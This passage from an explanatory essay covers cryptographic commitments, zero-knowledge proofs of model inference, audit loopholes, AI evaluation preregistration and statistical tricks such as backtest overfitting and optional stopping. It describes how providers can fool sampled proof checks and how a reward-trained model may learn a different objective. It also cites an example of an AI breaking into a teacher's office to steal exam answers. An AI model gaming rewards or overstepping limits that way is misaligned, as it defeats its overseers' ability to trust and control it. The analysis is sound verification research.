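Canetti and colleagues extend the idea from a portfolio to a mechanism, which is economists' term for a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome, such as the rules of an auction. Designers normally publish a mechanism so that they can't change it and participants can check that it treats them as promised. But publishing it may reveal secrets. In the paper's example, a buyer who sees how a seller set a price, and knows what the seller believes about demand, can work out the seller's costs.

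Canetti and colleagues' alternative has the same three steps as an ordinary mechanism. The designer publishes a commitment to the rules, with a zero-knowledge proof that they have certain properties, such as never leaving a participant worse off for taking part. The participants then make their reports. Finally, the designer announces the outcome, with a proof that it follows from the committed rules and the reports. They prove that this works for any mechanism, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the designer never has to reveal the rules to anyone.

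The proof in the first step can show that a hidden rule has a particular property, which a plain sealed envelope can't do. For example, a lender could seal its approval rule and prove in advance that the rule ignores applicants' postcodes. Applicants still couldn't see whether the rule was sensible in other ways, so someone has to choose the right properties for the lender to prove.

### An audit of credit scores

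*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that must convince an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model, but wants to keep the model secret. The bank hashes the compiled model, its weights and its lookup tables into one value, H(M). If the bank changes any of them, the hash changes and its old proofs no longer apply. A second hash fixes the set of test applicants that the regulator has approved. For each audited case, the bank proves that the committed model gave a particular score to an applicant from the approved set.

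The proof covers a slightly rounded copy of the model, because proof systems work with whole numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite relative errors of up to one part in a thousand. If a bank approves applicants below a 5% chance of default, an error of that size could reverse the result for someone at 4.998%. The bank should therefore commit to the rounded model and use it to make its real decisions.

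A more serious problem is that the bank could answer every audit question with the approved model and score its customers with another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. The bank can close it by giving each customer a proof for their own score, since it couldn't produce a valid proof if it had used a different model. If it provides proofs only for the auditor's cases, it needs other evidence, such as a hashed record of every score it issues or special hardware that reports which program it has loaded.

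### What proofs cost

For models of the size that many lenders use, computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a credit-scoring network with 7,800 parameters on a desktop computer. Generating a proof took 0.74 seconds, and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Generating the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the network, but proofs for 5,000 loan decisions would still take only about an hour.

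Large language models take much longer to prove, although proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds for each token, or word fragment, from a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable* (November 2026), Solberg proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. But *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors.

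| Model | Work proved | Proving time | Hardware | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring network | 1 score | 0.74 s | desktop computer | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| MobileNet image classifier | 1 image | 7.8 s | desktop computer | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s | 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | one graphics processor | Solberg |
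| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve) | 24 runs of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s | one graphics processor | Solberg |

The overhead figures for Solberg's proofs and FlashProve measure different things. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cover every generated token, but they aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve keeps the weights secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and an optional setting checks a whole reply against a looser standard.

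An overhead of 50 or 90 times is too much for every chatbot reply, but it hardly matters for a model that settles one prediction market. Solberg's system would also help with another problem, which is that a locked AI judge may give different answers to the same prompt. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the other requests being processed. Solberg replaces it with exact whole-number arithmetic, so the same prompt and random seed always give the same verdict. This changes the model somewhat. On a standard text, its first choice for the next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions.

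A provider that keeps its ordinary server running can't prove its replies this way. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead records the real calculation and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. If a tenth of the pieces are wrong, 44 random checks will find at least one error 99% of the time, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.01.

Song needs far more checks than that, because the provider's own software makes the random choice by hashing the record. A cheating provider can keep altering the record privately until the checks miss every bad piece. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If half the pieces are bad, 105 checks miss them all with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of those attempts succeeds is about 2⁻⁴¹. The same assurance against a provider that falsifies a tenth of the work takes 691 checks. Song's default threshold is half, so a provider can skip slightly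 less than half of the work on every reply and still pass.

Providers that can reveal parts of their model can use checks that need even less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the record of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens random paths through it. A full proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. But each check discloses some of the weights, and the assurance is statistical, as with Song's method.

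### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that y = f(x) doesn't show that x was true. Kocaoğullar and colleagues' bot trades when the price of a cryptocurrency moves far enough from its recent average. It keeps four numbers secret, including the period the average covers and how far the price must move to trigger a trade. For each decision, a program on a blockchain supplies the price and checks a zero-knowledge proof that the bot applied its published method correctly. Users can therefore be sure that the bot didn't invent the price, but if the source feeding the blockchain is wrong, the bot can make a bad trade and still produce a valid proof. Similarly, a lender could prove that it assessed an application correctly even if the applicant lied about their income.

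The secret numbers also need their own commitment. Without one, a proof shows only that some set of numbers would have led to the trade, and with four numbers to adjust, an operator could justify many trades. Kocaoğullar and colleagues let the bot's owner retrain the numbers periodically. To rule out numbers chosen in hindsight, users would need a new timestamped commitment before each new set takes effect.

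Luck and colleagues found a weakness in audits that use cryptographic proofs to certify a model's accuracy or fairness. In many of these schemes, the company sees the test data before it commits to a model. The company can then forge training data so that a model trained honestly on that data does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right on fewer than 30% of new cases from the same source. Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable.

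Every proof in such an audit can be valid, because the company did train the model as it said and the model did get those answers right. Even a proof of honest training would not expose the fraud, which is in the data. Luck and colleagues propose making the company commit to its model first, then testing the model on fresh data independent of it and its training. The auditor can't use a public benchmark, or reuse a test after the company has learned much of it. This makes audits more expensive, particularly in lending, where fresh outcomes arrive slowly.

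The last gap concerns systems that learn their behaviour. In the trading model, f is the score itself, so a proof that the model picked the strategy with the higher S shows that it followed its objective. A model trained on rewards contains no such formula. Its operator can commit to the reward function and prove which weights produced an answer, but the model may have learned a different objective that happened to earn the same rewards. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to come top in an exam, and which might break into the teacher's office to take the answers. A proof would confirm that the approved model produced that plan. Song therefore excludes from the guarantee any model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short.

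### Which system is running

Publication proves little by itself, as the recommendation engine of the social network X shows. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check whether the running system matched it. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) describes an invitation from SpaceXAI to help release the engine behind X's "For You" feed. Tang warns that publishing the weights in use could help fraudsters and "would not even pin which system was released".

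Anyone can hash published weights, but only the company can check which weights are on its servers. It could publish one set and run another, or run the published set and replace it later. The feed also depends on settings outside the weights. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* says of one release that the live feed probably used a different, specialised model, and that the published code seemed to lack the weightings that determine which posts get priority.

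Tang proposes three steps for AI models in general. First, the developer publishes a hash of each version it deploys, as part of the version's name, and runs the model so that others can reproduce its outputs exactly. Second, special hardware records the complete safety tests and certifies which version was tested. Third, the developer places that version in escrow and commits to when outsiders may see it. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that particular outputs came from the escrowed version.

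Replaying is harder for a feed than for a chatbot because the result depends on a user's private history and on every post available at that moment, all of which X would also have to seal. Using special hardware takes less computation than proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite tests on image models in which it at most about doubled the calculation time. But Song points out that users then have to trust the chip maker's keys, software and defences against physical snooping.

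### Exposing a change and refusing one

A hash, a timestamp and a log can expose a change, but none stops an operator from making it. In Kamimura's draft, which expires in January 2027 unless someone renews it, the trading system signs a record of each order, risk limit and change of settings, and auditors can later detect any alteration. If the operator raises λ at noon, the log can show the change, but the model still trades at the new value.

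Detection deters an operator from cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, or pF > g, where p is the chance of discovery, F is the penalty and g is the value of the change to the operator. Even a perfect log doesn't make discovery certain, because somebody has to read it, and at Two Sigma nobody reviewed the tickets. A large fine also doesn't deter an operator that will be bankrupt before anyone can collect it.

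A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, can block the change instead. It stores C and releases funds only when it receives a valid proof that the decision followed the rule in C. An operator with a different λ can't produce the proof, so the trade doesn't happen. This works only if the contract controls the money. A bank that pays out loans from its own accounts can ignore the contract. The operator must also be unable to replace the contract with one that stores a different C.

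Refusing unproved actions can be risky. Kocaoğullar and colleagues' system took 48.4 seconds on average to complete a trade, which is slow in a market crash. If the proving software fails, a contract that requires proofs will block even a sale that would have protected its users. A lending protocol could therefore refuse any unproved increase in borrowing limits, because borrowers can wait, but let an urgent sale of collateral go ahead with a signed record that the operator has to justify afterwards.

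## Which variables must be fixed

A cryptographic commitment holds an operator only to what is in the sealed file. An operator who seals only the risk-aversion coefficient λ is barely constrained, because changing other numbers can have the same effect as changing λ.

### Fixing λ alone

Suppose the trading model divides a client's money between a risky fund and a safe account. Let w be the share in the fund, μ the fund's expected return above the safe rate, and σ its volatility, which is the standard deviation of its returns. The client expects to earn wμ more than the safe rate, with a variance of w²σ², so the score from the first section becomes

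S(w) = wμ − (λ/2)w²σ²

The score is highest where its slope, μ − λwσ², is zero. The best share is therefore

w = μ / (λσ²)

With μ = 6%, σ = 20% and λ = 3, the model puts 0.06 ÷ (3 × 0.04) = 50% of the money in the fund. If the operator switches to a different estimate of volatility, which gives σ = 15%, the share rises to 0.06 ÷ (3 × 0.0225) = 89%. λ is still 3, so anyone who checks the commitment will find it intact, but the model invests as if σ were still 20% and λ had fallen to about 1.7.

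An operator can easily get a volatility estimate of 15% by leaving out a crash year. If the fund's volatility was 33% in the crash year and 15% in each of the next four, the estimate from all five years is about 20%. If the fund then falls by 30%, the client loses about 27% of their money under the 15% estimate, compared with 15% under the 20% estimate.

Volatility has more influence than λ because the formula squares it. Cutting σ by 10% raises the share as much as cutting λ by 19%. The expected return is the easiest number to argue about. With a volatility of 20%, the average of five years of returns has a standard error of 20 ÷ √5, or about 9 percentage points. An operator whose five-year average is 6% could therefore defend any forecast from −3% to 15%. At 15%, the formula puts 125% of the client's money in the fund, which requires borrowing.

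The operator should fix the method of estimating σ rather than freeze σ at 20%, because if the market really has become calmer, 89% is the right share for a client with a λ of 3. The method could be, for example, the standard deviation of the last 250 daily returns from a named source, recalculated every Monday. The estimate can then change, but the operator can't pick whichever method gives the most convenient answer.

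### A test for each variable

This example suggests a general test. An operator must fix a variable, or tie it to a fixed rule, if changing it could alter the decision or the verdict. Write the decision or verdict as D(v, u, x), where v is the variable in question, u stands for all the other settings and x for the data. The operator must fix v if there are two values it could take, v₁ and v₂, and some plausible u and x, for which

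D(v₁, u, x) ≠ D(v₂, u, x)

A variable that makes little or no difference with today's data and settings can matter with others, so checking only today's isn't enough. In the first section's example, strategy B wins at both λ = 3 and λ = 7, but with other returns, moving from 3 to 7 could change the winner. A tie-breaking rule rarely matters while scores have six decimal places, but it can settle many cases once somebody rounds the scores to whole numbers.

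| Variable | What to fix | One way to exploit it if left open |
|---|---|---|
| Gain function | The formula, including fees and taxes | Report returns before fees in a year of high fees |
| Risk coefficient | λ and the formula it belongs to | Lower λ after the riskier strategy has won |
| Constraints | Each limit and who may waive it | Lift a borrowing limit for one tempting trade |
| Benchmark | The index and its version | Switch to an index that did worse |
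| Estimators | The method and the length of the record | Shorten the record so that a crash drops out |
| Data source | The supplier, the field and a fallback | Use whichever exchange quoted the better price |
| Missing-data rule | How to count each kind of gap | Leave out borrowers who have stopped replying |
| Random seed | The seed, or a public draw that sets it | Rerun a test until a lucky sample passes |
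| Model version | A hash of the exact files | Test one version and put another into service |
| Tie-breaks | An order that nobody can influence | Favour a friend among applicants with equal scores |
| Observation points | The times of measurement | Measure just after a rally |
| Revision procedure | Who may change what, and how quickly | Abolish the notice period, then make the change |

Even a variable that looks minor, such as how to count missing records, can reverse a verdict. Suppose a lender promises to withdraw its approval model if more than 5% of borrowers default. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 40 have defaulted and another 60 have no repayment record because of a computer fault. The default rate is 4.0% if the lender counts those 60 as having paid, 4.3% if it leaves them out, and 10% if it counts them as defaults. Only in the last case must the lender withdraw the model.

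The random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can matter as much. Suppose a test draws 500 questions at random from a large pool and requires 85% correct. A model that would get 83% of the whole pool right has about a 13% chance of passing on a single draw. A tester who tries ten seeds and reports the best result has about a 75% chance of reporting a pass.

Nearly every setting meets the test for being fixed, so a list of fixed variables will probably miss something, as when Two Sigma locked its code but not the parameters. A safer approach is to seal the code and the complete configuration by default, and list only what may change and by what rule. A trading model's list might include its nightly forecasts, as long as the forecasting method is sealed.

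Hard limits also make the other variables less dangerous, so an operator who can't fix every estimator can still fix a limit on their effect. If the client's contract caps the fund's share at 60%, switching to a lower volatility estimate raises it from 50% to 60% instead of 89%.

### PRML and ERC-8412

Two recent proposals list what to fix in advance. One is PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), an open format for recording an AI test's pass criteria before anyone runs the test. According to the documentation of falsify, the program that creates and checks these records, each record contains a metric, a comparator such as "at least", a threshold, a hash of the test data and a random seed. In the documentation's example, a model must be at least 85% accurate and passes with 93.4%. If somebody lowers the threshold to 80% afterwards, the program reports tampering.

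Those fields don't include the model version, the wording of the prompt or the maximum length of an answer. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* documents an adapter for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and shows a record that also includes the model version and the number of test questions.

The settings that PRML leaves free may matter a great deal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects published test results from many organisations. Three of them tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same set of mathematics problems, MATH-500, and their scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues think differences in the test set-up are the likely cause. With a threshold of 85%, GPT-5 would fail at the lowest score and pass at the highest.

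A larger gap is that the person running the test types in the result. falsify acknowledges this, and also warns that a timestamp doesn't show that the run came after registration. A tester could run the model, see 86% and then register a threshold of 85%. One remedy is to select the questions from a large pool, using a seed from a public random draw held after registration. A tester who had run the model earlier would then have used the wrong questions, although somebody still has to check the reported score.

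*ERC-8412*, a proposed standard for smart contracts on Ethereum, is meant for work that nobody can check by repeating the calculation, such as a market report that a company buys from an AI agent. Before the agent delivers anything, the buyer registers a hash of the acceptance criteria and a list of items, marking which are required and which can be waived. A verifier later records each item as met, waived, unmet or not applicable, and gives an overall verdict. If a required item is unmet, the contract blocks the verdict "satisfied".

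Suppose the report must cover five competitors and cite its sources. If the verifier records the source requirement as unmet, nobody can enter "satisfied" for the report as a whole. Many existing designs release payment when the hash of the delivered file matches an earlier commitment. According to the proposal, a match shows only that the buyer got the promised file, since a useless report's hash matches just as well as a good one's.

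The verifier still decides whether each item is met, and one who wants to pass a poor report can mark missing sources as present. The author replies that a critic can then challenge a specific false entry, which is better than a single unexplained score. The current draft also fixes the verifier's identity at registration. PRML doesn't fix who judges, and the table above should arguably have a row for this.

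The public discussion of ERC-8412 shows how hard it is to write complete rules. One reviewer imagined a case in which work must meet every required item and at least two optional ones. The work meets all the required items and one optional item, but the other optional item does not apply. The work has met too few optional items to pass, but the draft allows the verdict "not satisfied" only when at least one item is unmet. An item that does not apply does not count as unmet, so no verdict complies with all the rules. Anyone who seals criteria should first test them on unusual combinations like this one.

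Both proposals are young. falsify froze PRML's second version in May 2026. That version has four implementations, all written by the project itself. The project set a public target of three outside contributors within 14 days and got none. In October it registered six pass marks for a test of a text watermark, then reported that 4 of 12 outcomes missed them. This shows that the method can produce an unwelcome result, though only in a test run by the people promoting it. ERC-8412 is still a draft, and its author is changing the rules in response to reviewers.

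Neither list covers estimators in general. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, comes closer because it calls for evaluators to choose and justify their data analysis methods and estimators at the design stage.

### Preregistration in AI testing today

falsify cites two figures to show how rarely AI testers fix their criteria in advance. The better-known one is from Reuel and colleagues, whose database has a field for a link to a preregistration. It was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

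That zero is weak evidence that testers don't preregister, because the count would have been the same even if many had. Reuel and colleagues left out decisions that testers make before a run, because published results seldom contain them. They also filled most of their database automatically from two existing collections, neither of which has a field for preregistration.

Some research on AI evaluation is preregistered. Reuel and colleagues preregistered their literature review. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, registered its hypotheses and its rule for missing values, and lists where it departed from the plan. It notes that the registration's timestamp is earlier than the posting of the manuscript, though the timestamp should be compared with the date of the results.

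Reuel and colleagues checked whether the published records for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 93.9%. Testers may have fixed these settings beforehand, but readers can't check settings that were never published.

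For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. The database does not include all public results, so these percentages describe only what the researchers could collect.

falsify's other figure is its own. It read the 29 case studies published through Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme in which companies have their AI applications tested. In only three could a reader work out the rule that separated a good result from a bad one. The project sells help with recording such rules, so it has an interest in the answer, but it has published its classification of each document for others to dispute.

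Sandbox participants are expected to think about thresholds. A programme overview from the AI Verify Foundation, which helps run the sandbox, lists "interpretation/thresholds" among the details of a test, meaning how the testers decided what counted as good or bad. But participants are expected to publish only limited details, and not the test results. The other 26 may have agreed on thresholds with their testers in private. The count therefore measures only what is public, which is what matters to anyone outside the contract.

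Official guidance is moving towards stating more in advance. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covering how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests and report results. The guidance would be voluntary, and NIST says consistent practices in this area are only beginning to emerge.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, built on that draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to specify what they are testing for before they develop or run a test, define precisely what they want to measure, and include this in their report. Readers can learn the test's purpose from the report, but they cannot verify when the evaluator chose it.

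### Recording what else was tried

An operator can fix every variable in the table and still mislead people by first trying hundreds of combinations on old data and then sealing the one that looks best. In finance, this is called backtest overfitting, where a backtest is a calculation of how a strategy would have performed in the past. The mathematician David Bailey and the investment researcher Marcos López de Prado have done much to publicise the problem.

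The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of performance, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility. A strategy with no merit has a true ratio of zero, but over five years luck typically moves the measured yearly ratio by about 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, in either direction. Someone who tests many worthless strategies and keeps the best will mostly be selecting for luck.

| Worthless strategies tried | Average Sharpe ratio of the best | Ratio that luck beats only 5% of the time |
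|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 45 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.74 |

These figures assume five years of normally distributed returns and independent strategies. If the safe rate is zero, strategies A and B from the first section have Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.75, so the best of ten worthless strategies would on average look better than A and nearly as good as B. A worthless strategy chosen in advance has a 1.3% chance of reaching a ratio of 1. Among 45 such strategies, the chance that at least one reaches 1 is 44%. Bailey, López de Prado and two colleagues advised trying no more than about 45 independent versions on five years of data.

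Choices about the evaluation function add to the number of attempts. Five values of λ, three volatility windows, four benchmarks and two missing-data rules give 120 ways to score a single strategy. Many of them will produce similar results, so they count as fewer than 120 independent attempts, but more than one.

A reader who sees only the winning version can't tell which row of the table applies. A ratio of 1.2 is good evidence if it came from one attempt and very weak evidence if it came from a thousand. The operator should record every version it tried, with its settings and score, so that readers can require a higher ratio when there were more attempts.

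Sealing the winning strategy after the search leaves its backtest as unreliable as before, but it stops the operator from switching again, so next year's returns will be a fair test of a single strategy. That test takes a year. In the meantime, readers can use a log of attempts to discount the old results, but an operator can run trials on a computer that keeps no log. A stronger safeguard is for someone else to hold the test data and count how often the operator uses it.

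Some tests need repeated attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do and keeps adjusting the prompts because the model refuses or misunderstands a task. The Network asks such evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and warns that the adjustments can overfit.

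In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer can have the opposite incentive, to try too few prompts, because a weak search makes the model look safer. Readers would see this in the same log, and could give a reassuring result little weight if the tester stopped after three prompts.

### The GhostDrift theorem

GhostDrift Research Project's *GhostDrift Limit Theorem* (2026) makes a stronger claim for such logs, saying it proves mathematically that nobody can fix responsibility for a decision without a log of the exploration that led to it.

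The paper calls the full circumstances of a decision its context, and what remains on record its trace. Let C be the set of possible contexts, X the set of possible traces, and Φ the function that gives the trace each context leaves. The paper defines responsibility as "fixable" if some function R recovers every context from its trace:

R(Φ(c)) = c for every c in C

The context can be recovered from the trace only if no two contexts leave the same trace. If a trading model's record contains only "bought A", the operator may have set λ to 2 in January or cut it from 4 to 2 that morning. Both leave the same trace, so no function can recover which happened.

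The theorem assumes that there are enough contexts to map onto every subset of X. Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so some contexts must share a trace. The proof is correct, but the assumption is far stronger than necessary. With ten possible traces, it requires at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts, but eleven would guarantee that two share a trace.

The proposed solution is to add a log, ℓ(c), that differs between any two contexts with the same trace, so that the trace and log together identify the context. This only restates the requirement, because a record identifies the context if and only if no two contexts have the same record.

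The paper's example undermines the claim about exploration. In that example, a unique commit hash, a code that identifies one saved version of a file, would be enough to restore responsibility. But the hash need not contain anything about the strategies that the operator tried and rejected. Formally, a serial number would also be enough. An auditor can't learn anything from either without the file it refers to.

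An auditor also doesn't usually need to recover the whole context. The auditor can tell from a trace who changed λ if the same person made the change in every context that shares that trace, even if those contexts differ in other ways. Knowing who made the change doesn't establish whether that person was to blame for it.

The theorem therefore shows only that nobody can recover information the record has lost. It does give log designers a reason to ask whether an honest and a dishonest history would leave the same entries. The reason to record failed attempts comes from the statistics of backtests, which show how much a hidden search can change what a result means.

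### Words that stay the same while their meaning moves

Even a complete list leaves room for discretion if its terms are vague. Suppose a lender seals a promise to suspend its approval model after any "material" rise in defaults. If the default rate then goes from 4.0% to 4.4%, managers can call the rise material or immaterial depending on whether they want to replace the model, and the sealed file will still match its hash. ERC-8412 has the same weakness if one of its required items is "adequate sources".

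The lender can replace the word with a number, such as half a percentage point. This removes most of the argument but may not serve the promise's purpose. A rise of 0.4 points could be serious if it came entirely from one town where the lender had just started lending. Staff who know the limit can also delay recording a few defaults to stay under it.

Alternatively, the lender can keep the word and fix how people apply it, with written definitions and a set of decided examples. Before sealing them, the lender can ask two people to judge the same past cases separately and see how often they agree. Similarly, two reviewers in a study by Reuel and colleagues used a written codebook to sort 730 recommendations from the literature into categories. For categories that allowed only one label, their agreement was between 0.87 and 0.90, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1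 is perfect agreement.

That is high, but sorting recommendations is easier than deciding whether something is good enough, and neither reviewer could lose money because of a label.

The lender could also fix the judge, for example by locking a language model and its prompt, as Hall suggests for prediction markets. The managers then can't reinterpret "material", but any systematic error in how the model interprets it is locked in too. A human judge can notice that a case is unlike any of the examples, and needs some discretion to deal with it. The lender should name an independent person for this role before the figures arrive.

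## Choosing observation points

Even an independent judge with clear definitions has to read the figures at a particular time. An operator who chooses that time after seeing the results can get a more favorable verdict without changing the formula or the data.

### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose a bank compares two approval models that are equally good. It declares a winner if the difference between them is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. If the bank tests once, after a year, it has a 5% chance of declaring a false winner. If it tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant difference, the chance rises to about 14%.

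| Evenly spaced looks | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Tests on five separate samples would give a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of at least one false winner. The chance is lower here because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. But it rises with every look, and a bank that kept collecting data and testing forever would be certain to find a false winner eventually.

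Choosing among independent readings helps the operator more. Suppose a lender's true default rate is 5%, and it measures the rate on a fresh sample each month with a standard error of half a percentage point. The lowest of ten readings is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, so a lender that reports the lowest can expect to report about 4.2%.

### Backdated stock options

Many American executives once received stock options whose value depended on a grant date that the company could choose in hindsight. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. If the company waits a few weeks and then records the day with the lowest price as the grant date, the executive can buy the shares for less. According to the SEC, an administrator at Peregrine Systems did this by looking back over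 the period between quarterly board meetings.

The gain from backdating grows with the number of days to choose from. If a share price moves at random with a daily volatility of 2%, the lowest price among today and the previous two trading days is on average about 1.4% below today's. The average gap rises to about 11% if the choice includes the previous sixty trading days.

Before August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a stock option grant. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then required them to report within two business days. In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie (2006) used this change as a natural experiment. If companies were picking grant dates in hindsight, share prices would tend to fall before the recorded date and rise after it, and the pattern would shrink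 once grants had to be reported quickly. If executives were instead predicting their share price well, or timing company news around their grants, the new deadline should make little difference.

Heron and Lie compared 1,647 grants to chief executives of large companies before the new rule with 1,578 after it. They left out grants made on the anniversary of an earlier one, since the company had probably scheduled those. They then measured abnormal returns, meaning a share's return minus the return a standard model predicts from the wider market's performance. Before the rule, abnormal returns were -5.6% in the month or so up to the grant and 3.7% in the month or so after it. Under the rule, they were -1.0% and 1.0%, so the pattern had shrunk by nearly 80%.

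About a fifth of executives broke the rule by filing late, so the researchers could compare grants by length of delay, this time at companies of all sizes.

| Trading days from grant to filing | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| 2 | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| 3 | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than 3 | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

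The returns in the top row are too small to distinguish from zero. Among executives who filed after two or three days, the abnormal returns came mostly in the few days around the grant, the only days they could have chosen from. Late filers may have differed in other ways, and companies may have behaved better after 2002 because investors were watching them more closely, but neither possibility explains this pattern.

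The new rule shortened the time in which somebody could rewrite the grant date, but it didn't tell companies when to grant options. Heron and Lie think ending the practice would take a deadline of one day at most. Prompt timestamps limit the operator of an automated system in the same way.

### Spending the error

Sometimes people have good reasons to look at the data early. Doctors running a three-year drug trial can't wait until the end to find out whether the drug is killing patients. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a method, now known as an error-spending rule, for looking several times without raising the overall chance of a false result.

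The rule treats the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, the researchers fix a function α(t), which gives the share of error they may have used once a fraction t of the planned data is in. It starts at α(0) = 0 and ends at α(1) = 5%. At each look, they set the bar so that the chance of a first false result at that look is

α(t now) − α(t at the previous look)

A popular choice of function spends almost nothing early on. With five evenly spaced looks, it gives these levels:

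| Data collected | Error spent so far | Significance level at this look |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 4.2% |

Only a very large difference can end the trial at the first look. In return, the final test is nearly as easy to pass as it would have been with no early looks.

The researchers can add or skip looks, because the function gives a budget for any t. They have to fix the function and the total amount of data in advance, since t is measured against that total. They also can't let the results so far influence when they look next, as a bank would if it checked again the next day because of a near miss.

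### A bet that anyone can stop

Anytime-valid tests remove that condition too. They hold whenever somebody decides to stop, for whatever reason, and the simplest ones work like a bet.

Suppose an operator says its model can predict whether a market will rise or fall the next day, and a sceptic thinks it does no better than a coin flip. They start with $1 of play money and bet 20% of the current balance each day on the model's prediction, at even odds. A correct prediction multiplies the balance by 1.2, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.8. If the sceptic is right, the expected multiplier is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1, so the expected balance stays at $1.

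The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if M is a sum of money that starts at 1, never falls below zero and has no tendency to grow, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, a model with no skill has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the bet runs and however often people check it. Fair bets can't raise the expected amount above the original $1, even if the bettor stops on reaching $20. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would make the expected amount more than $1.

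Now suppose the model is right 60% of the time. After 100 days with 60 correct predictions, the bet has grown to 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ = $7.49, which is not enough. After 150 days with 90 correct, it has reached $20.50, and the operator can stop and claim success. The model would have passed an ordinary test planned for exactly 100 days, because a coin gets 60 or more right only 2.8% of the time. The bet takes fifty days longer here because it lets the operator stop at any point.

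An operator who uses such a test needs to fix the claim under test, the starting date, the $20 target and the rule for setting stakes, but not the observation times. The stake can change from day to day, as long as the operator sets it before learning that day's outcome. The operator also has to include every day's outcome in the result. An operator who starts a new bet each month and reports only the most successful one is again choosing the best of many readings.

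Reaching $20 is evidence that the model has some skill, but not a good measure of how much. An operator will usually stop after a lucky run, so the success rate on that day tends to be too high.

These methods only help people who are testing a claim. When a reading determines who pays whom, as the settlement price of the JELLYJELLY contract did, any choice of when to take it moves money from one side to the other, so the time has to be fixed in advance.

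### The four o'clock fix

A fixed observation time also carries a risk of manipulation, because people know in advance when to try to influence the measurement. A well-known example is the WM/Reuters fix, a set of exchange rates calculated at 4 p.m. London time that investment funds around the world use to value their foreign holdings. Until February 2015, the rates for major currencies were based on trading in a one-minute window centered on 4 p.m.

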